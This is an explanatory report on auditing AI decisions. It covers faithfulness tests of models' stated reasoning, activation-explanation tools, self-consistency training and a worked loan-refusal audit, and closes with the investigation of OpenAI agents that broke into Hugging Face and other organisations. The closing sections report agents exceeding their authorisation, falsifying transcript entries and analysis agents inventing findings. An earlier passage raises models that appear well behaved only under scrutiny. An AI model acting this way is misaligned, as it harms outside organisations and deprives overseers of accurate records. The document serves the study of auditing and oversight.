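The test covered five open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. On logic questions, the average drop was 64 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and about 15 for Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the same number of other active concepts had almost no effect. The amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. When overlap was above the median, the chance of an above-median effect was 54%, compared with 50% for a random guess. In a case study, some of the concepts that mattered never appeared in the written reasoning.

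These results are good evidence against judging reasoning by its resemblance to the model's internal activity, but weaker evidence about whether any particular explanation is true. Removing the strongest concepts, shared or not, had only a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones, so the shared ones may matter mainly because they are strong. The test also included only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. In the loan case, employment and postcode could both be among the shared concepts, and a large drop would not show that the model had mentioned only one of them.

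### Tools that put activations into words

Other tools try to make activations readable. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. An investigator could apply the autoencoder to the activation at the word "refuse" and check whether the description mentions the postcode.

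*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026) cites a finding by Blank and colleagues that nearly every one of these descriptions includes some claim that the surrounding text directly contradicts. It also cites an early version by Chalnev whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. A description can therefore identify an activation without describing it accurately. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. Chen's alternative training method limited this increase.

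In the most direct test of whether such tools explain ordinary behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. They scored it by how often it gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one, where 0.5 is guessing. For Gemma 3, the results were:

| What the predictor could use | Score |
|---|---|
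| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |
| Transcript and an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations | 0.810 |
| Transcript and a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 |

None of the tools helped. The natural language autoencoder's output usually mentioned both the fact in question and the behaviour, but it explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. This tool reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's score as a predictor from 0.793 to 0.654.

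The tools have done better at finding behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into a model, perhaps because these leave unusual traces. They may also improve. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) reports extensions that reduce false claims and perform better on auditing tasks, including detecting whether a hint misled a model, though prolonged training worsened some auditing results. For now, an investigator should use these tools to suggest what to test, and base conclusions on the tests with altered prompts.

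### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Developers could also try to make stated reasons more reliable. The position paper by Pres and colleagues, from August 2026, proposes training models for self-consistency. Ordinary training scores each output separately, so a model can learn to make decisions and write plausible explanations without the two matching. Self-consistency training would score them together, giving a high score when an explanation correctly predicts what the model does on related inputs. A model that cited short employment as its reason would score lower if longer employment made no difference to its decisions.

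Training can then change either the explanations or the behaviour so that the two match. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tried both on Llama-3.1-8B in *Self-CTRL*, an earlier paper from an overlapping team. Llama stated rules for when it would refuse requests, and another model wrote new requests that Llama should refuse under those rules. Llama originally refused 36% of them. After its explanations were trained to match its behaviour, the figure was 92%, and it still complied with 99% of the requests that its rules allowed. Training the behaviour instead cut the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful content from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%.

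Gains on one kind of test don't always carry over to others. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded chains of thought that let another model predict the answer to an altered question. Accuracy rose by 35 points when the alteration was a planted hint, but by only 2 points for more varied alterations. The improvement did not extend to hints that argued against an answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that training helped models predict whether a specific edit would change their behaviour, even in unfamiliar settings. When they trained models to write open-ended explanations, the explanations helped weak readers predict the model's behaviour but misled strong ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong.

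It is also unclear whether a model has any special knowledge of itself. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, a different model trained on the same data predicted a model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. But *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B was the best at predicting the results of activation patching on Qwen3-8B.

Pres and colleagues discuss several objections to their proposal. A model can satisfy a consistency test trivially, for instance by refusing everything. In the Self-CTRL experiments, models often drifted towards claiming to follow the rule "be safe", which is hard to contradict and predicts almost nothing. The researchers countered this with structured questions, extra rewards and a panel of AI judges. Strict consistency might also make models less capable on tasks where flexibility helps. People who judge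 consistency may reward explanations that merely sound convincing.

The most serious objection is that a model could be consistent and still deceptive. Pressure to behave consistently might encourage it to form a stable picture of itself, including of when it is being tested, and to appear well behaved under scrutiny. Pres and colleagues reply that a model trained to describe its behaviour faithfully might report a deceptive aim, and that deception becomes harder to sustain as the tests become more varied. Both claims are plausible but unproven. The Self-CTRL experiments did not include deliberately adversarial inputs, and the researchers expect the method to miss rare behaviours.

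Past decisions are also harder to explain because training changes the model. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained on explanations of their original behaviour came to give explanations that matched their changed behaviour instead. That is desirable for future decisions, but it doesn't help explain a refusal from before the training.

### Which claims each level of access supports

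The table assumes that the lender can still run the same model on the original prompt.

| Access | Claims it can support about the refusal | Claims it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | Altering the postcode lowers the refusal rate for this application by about 42 points; altering employment lowers it by 10 points at most | How the model used the postcode; that no untested fact mattered |
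| Token probabilities | The same claims from fewer runs, and smaller effects, if the recommendation comes before any reasoning | The same as for output only |
| Weights | Where in the model the postcode affected the answer; whether the answer depends on concepts also active after the reasoning; in simple cases, whether the model used the method it described | That the account includes every cause; that a readable description of an activation is true without a separate test |

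## How an auditor works from the records

Testing a stated reason starts with a decision that somebody already doubts, but an auditor often has no complaint to start from and must find out from several million records whether the lender's system works as it should. Nobody can check them all by hand, so the auditor has to decide what order to work in and how to draw conclusions from a sample.

### The order of work

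An audit of the lender's system could go like this:

1. Fix the scope and the criteria. The scope is the systems, versions and dates the audit covers. The criteria are the rules to judge them by, such as the AI Act's duties, the lender's own change procedure and a minimum accuracy for extracted incomes. The auditor should write these down first, because it is easy to pick a lenient standard after seeing the results.
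2. Test that the records are complete. The auditor compares the log with the loan management system and checks its hashes against a root that an outsider holds. This has to come before sampling, since a sample from an incomplete log can't include the missing decisions.
3. Trace outputs back. For each decision in a random sample, the auditor looks up the versions that produced it and the approval for each version.
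4. Trace changes forward. The auditor takes a change from the approvals register, finds the first decisions the system made with it, and compares them with the last decisions before it.
5. Replay some of the sampled decisions from their recorded inputs and versions.
6. Test the stated reasons, for example by comparing refusal letters with each input's share of the score.
7. Report the findings, how the auditor chose the sample, and any tests that were impossible.

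Financial auditors also work in both directions. They trace entries in the accounts back to invoices to catch invented entries, and trace invoices forward to the accounts to catch missing ones. In the lender's case, tracing back catches decisions made with a version that nobody approved. It would have found nothing wrong with the refused loan, because a team leader had approved template 12. Tracing forward from template 12 would have had a better chance of finding the problem, because the recorded incomes of many applicants with two jobs dropped on 1 March. The lender has released only a few dozen configuration bundles, so the auditor can trace every change forward and needs to sample only the decisions.

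### How many records to check

If a share *p* of all decisions is faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* decisions contains no faults is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a fault rate of 5% and a sample of 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. An auditor who finds no faults in 59 records can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 5%. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 299 records. If the sample contains a fault, the auditor needs more records to support the same claim:

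| Claim, with 95% confidence | Records needed if none is faulty | Records needed if one is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fault rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Fault rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Fault rate below 0.08% | 3,744 | About 5,930 |

The auditor has to choose the sample size in advance, because adding records after an unwelcome result until the numbers look acceptable makes the stated confidence too high. The sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of decisions, as long as that total is much larger than the sample.

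The last row of the table shows the rate at which template 12 misread incomes. A random sample of 299 would have only a 21% chance of including any of these cases. A sample of 299 with no faulty decisions would be good evidence that fewer than 1% of all decisions were faulty, but a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 500 faulty decisions a day at this lender.

The auditor should therefore also sample groups in which a fault is more likely, such as applicants whose statements show two regular payments. If template 12 misread the income of even a tenth of these applicants, a sample of 59 of their records would have only a 0.2% chance of missing the fault.

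The arithmetic is correct only if the auditor recognises every fault in the sample. A missing approval is easy to see, but a false income of €2,400 looks ordinary until someone checks the bank statements. The auditor also has to draw the sample personally from the full list of decisions, because a lender that picks the files can leave out those that would embarrass it.

### The refused loan, from release to rollback

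The applicant's complaint gives the lender's auditor a specific decision to trace. The reconstruction below uses the records from the earlier stages of the case and adds dates for July, all of them invented.

| Date (times in UTC) | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2026 | The lender releases bundle 32, in which template 12 asks for "monthly salary" instead of "total regular income from all sources"; a team leader approves it as a "formatting change" | Manifests of bundles 31 and 32; approvals register |
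| 3 March, 14:03:07 | The language model reads the statements and returns €2,400 | Record 7041-A |
| 3 March, 14:03:09 | The scoring model estimates a 9.0% chance of default, and the cut-off rule proposes a refusal | Record 7041-B |
| 3 March, 15:26:45 | Officer 118 confirms the refusal after 41 seconds without opening the statements | Record 7041-C |
| 3 March, 15:27:02 | The language model drafts a letter that gives "short employment history" as the reason | Record 7041-D |
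| 6 July | The applicant complains, and the lender suspends deletion of the file | Complaint; log entry for the hold |
| 8 July | The auditor compares record 7041-A with the statements and finds a second salary of €1,000 | Bank statements; audit notes |
| 10 July | In a replay, template 12 returns €2,400 in all 100 runs and template 11 returns it in three | Stored outputs of the replay |
| 13 July | The lender restores bundle 31 and extends the hold to every refusal made with template 12 | Change record; log entry for the hold |

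The auditor found the misread income by comparing record 7041-A with the statements. The later records all agree with an income of €2,400, so an auditor who checked only whether the records were consistent with each other would have found no problem. The manifests showed that only the prompt template in the bundle had changed, and the replay confirmed that the new wording caused the mistake. With the correct income, the lender would have granted the loan.

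The approvals register identifies the team leader, but the lender shouldn't put all the blame on one person. The release process let a change to an income question go through without a test of incomes, and the review screen let an officer confirm a refusal without opening the evidence.

Template 12 was in use for about 135 days and produced wrong incomes for 40 applicants a day, or roughly 5,400 in total. The lender would have refused some of them anyway. To find the others, it lists every refusal made with bundle 32 and extracts the incomes again from the stored statements. It doesn't need the original language model for this, because it isn't trying to reproduce the error. Staff check each case where the two figures differ, and the lender runs the corrected income through scoring model 4.2. It should reassess everyone whose estimate falls to 8% or less. The search should also cover the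 months before March, because template 11 occasionally produced the same error.

The only unanswered question is why the language model wrote "short employment history". The lender could change the facts in the prompt to find out what usually makes the model mention employment. But it can't show what produced those words on 3 March without a stored seed or the model's weights.

### Internal auditors, certifiers and regulators

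The loan reconstruction depended on the lender opening all its files. Who an auditor works for largely determines how much the auditor can see and how freely the auditor can report it.

In 2020 Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed a procedure for auditing an AI system inside the company that builds it, before release. It starts with scoping, in which auditors review the intended use and the possible harms. In the mapping stage they interview staff and list the ways the system could fail. They then collect the system's documents and treat a missing document as a finding. After testing the system, they compare the results with the company's stated principles and recommend what to change, or whether to release it.

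Internal auditors can examine training data and unreleased versions that outsiders rarely see. But they depend on the company for their jobs, and the public may never learn what they found. The mapping stage would probably have helped most with template 12, because anyone who lists the ways an extracted income could be wrong should soon think of people with two employers.

A company can also pay an outside body to certify it under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifying bodies, including the competence of their auditors. The certificate covers how the organisation manages its AI, not whether a given model is accurate. A certifier who sampled template 12 would find a test and a named approver,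 and a careful one would ask why the test covered only the format of the answers. The lender could still hold the certificate and refuse this applicant.

Regulators have powers that a hired auditor lacks. Under Article 21 of the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must answer an authority's reasoned request with the documents needed to show that the system complies, and give access to the automatic logs it controls. For credit scoring, this duty and the logging duties both start in December 2027. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as they need it for their work. For a lender, the market surveillance authority would normally be the national financial supervisor. These authorities can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and the data, documents and tests have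 proved insufficient.

### Why sending prompts is too little

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors can't examine an AI system rigorously if they can only send it prompts and read the answers. An auditor can try only a limited number of prompts, so they may miss a fault that only an unusual input triggers. With access to the model's weights, the auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, or train the model further to uncover abilities it doesn't normally show. An auditor who sees only the answers also can't easily tell whether the model behaved well or a separate filter removed its bad answers.

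Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see material outside the model, such as the code, training data, documentation and internal test results. The loan case supports this. An auditor who could only send prompts to the lender's system in July might have noticed that it misread two salaries, but wouldn't have learned that the wording had changed on 1 March or who had approved the change.

Companies have several reasons to limit access. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and logs can contain customers' personal data. Internal documents may reveal trade secrets or give a claimant evidence for a lawsuit. Protecting weights and personal data is a good reason to control how an auditor works, but the risk of a lawsuit is a poor reason to keep the auditor out. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tools on weights they can't download, or having them work on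 site under a duty of confidentiality. On-site access protects the company's secrets but lets the company decide how long the auditor stays.

### An outside team at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion primarily to a research model that the company used only internally. The agents were not a deployed product, but the investigators had to do much of what the lender's auditor did, with far more data.

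OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days on site over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

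OpenAI set the period to investigate, from 26 June to 13 July, and said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Almost all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and how they reasoned. The investigators were not to assess whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation worked.

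The first evidence was a set of about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection helps to reconstruct an attack but is a poor basis for estimating how many agents behaved in a given way. After the investigators raised this problem, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, which it chose with a simple search for agents that had used the agents' main message channel. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

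To test whether the larger set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because the transcripts had gaps, the investigators had only a bit over 90% of the activity itself. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even finding all 100 actions would show only that less than 3% was missing.

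METR estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, although all the cases it found were small and obvious. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed approximate times and checked them against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.

Three people couldn't read this much text in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR didn't notice the model lying about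 the evidence, but wasn't confident that it would have detected a lie. In a similar audit, investigators could add some transcripts with known faults and count how many the AI finds. They could also have another developer's model repeat part of the work.

METR had earlier described the access that investigators need after an incident of this kind, as The Decoder reported. At OpenAI it got only part of this:

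| Access METR considers necessary | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved, to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning, most of them with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

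OpenAI withheld the research model, saying that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited that version to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property, while the private version had more than 100. METR states that, apart from the redactions it describes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

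Critics called the team too small and the scope too narrow. They also argued that an investigation isn't independent if the company being investigated chooses the dates, can redact the report and decides whether to invite the investigators again. Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the team back and given it more data when the earlier evidence proved inadequate. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent and stood by its findings, but acknowledged that its desire not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

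The critics are right about independence, but their objections apply more to what the report omits than to what it found. The investigators tested their main dataset and disclosed its gaps, so their answers to the seven questions deserve considerable weight. Those answers provide little evidence about OpenAI's conduct before or after the attack. OpenAI covered those periods in its own 37-page report, published the same day as METR's 91-page report. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the agreed scope.

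### OpenAI's review of its own records

The Hugging Face inquiry also turned up evidence of other incidents, so OpenAI began a much wider search of its records. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI expected this search to take months (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). About 100 people had been involved in some way in the Hugging Face inquiry alone.

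By early October, the review covered 50 petabytes of data and was costing OpenAI more than $500,000 a day (Kitson, *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, 2026). At that rate, three months would cost at least $45 million. Fifty petabytes is 50 million gigabytes, or about 45,000 years of the lender's full decision records. By then, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity*, 2026).

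Random sampling can put a limit on how common incidents are, but it is of little use for a search like this because OpenAI has to find each incident to warn the organisation affected. A targeted search finds only the kinds of activity somebody thought to look for. Outside researchers discovered many of the incidents, and in several cases OpenAI had not noticed its agents' actions for months. A separate log of every request agents sent to outside systems would have been much smaller than 50 petabytes, and OpenAI could have sorted it by the organisation contacted.

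People familiar with the inquiry told Seetharaman and colleagues that it was tightly restricted and shaped by company lawyers. Reuters had also reported that the lawyers discouraged investigators from extending the Hugging Face inquiry to other incidents. OpenAI denies that they did. Outsiders can't settle the dispute from the published reports, but an auditor could check the claim if OpenAI had kept a dated record of each decision about the inquiry's scope, including the reasons and who made it.

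The number of incidents is also in dispute. In mid-September one person briefed on the review put it at roughly two dozen and rising. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and had missed warnings (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). The later figure may include newly discovered cases, or California may be counting events that OpenAI wouldn't call incidents. Without a shared definition, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from new evidence.
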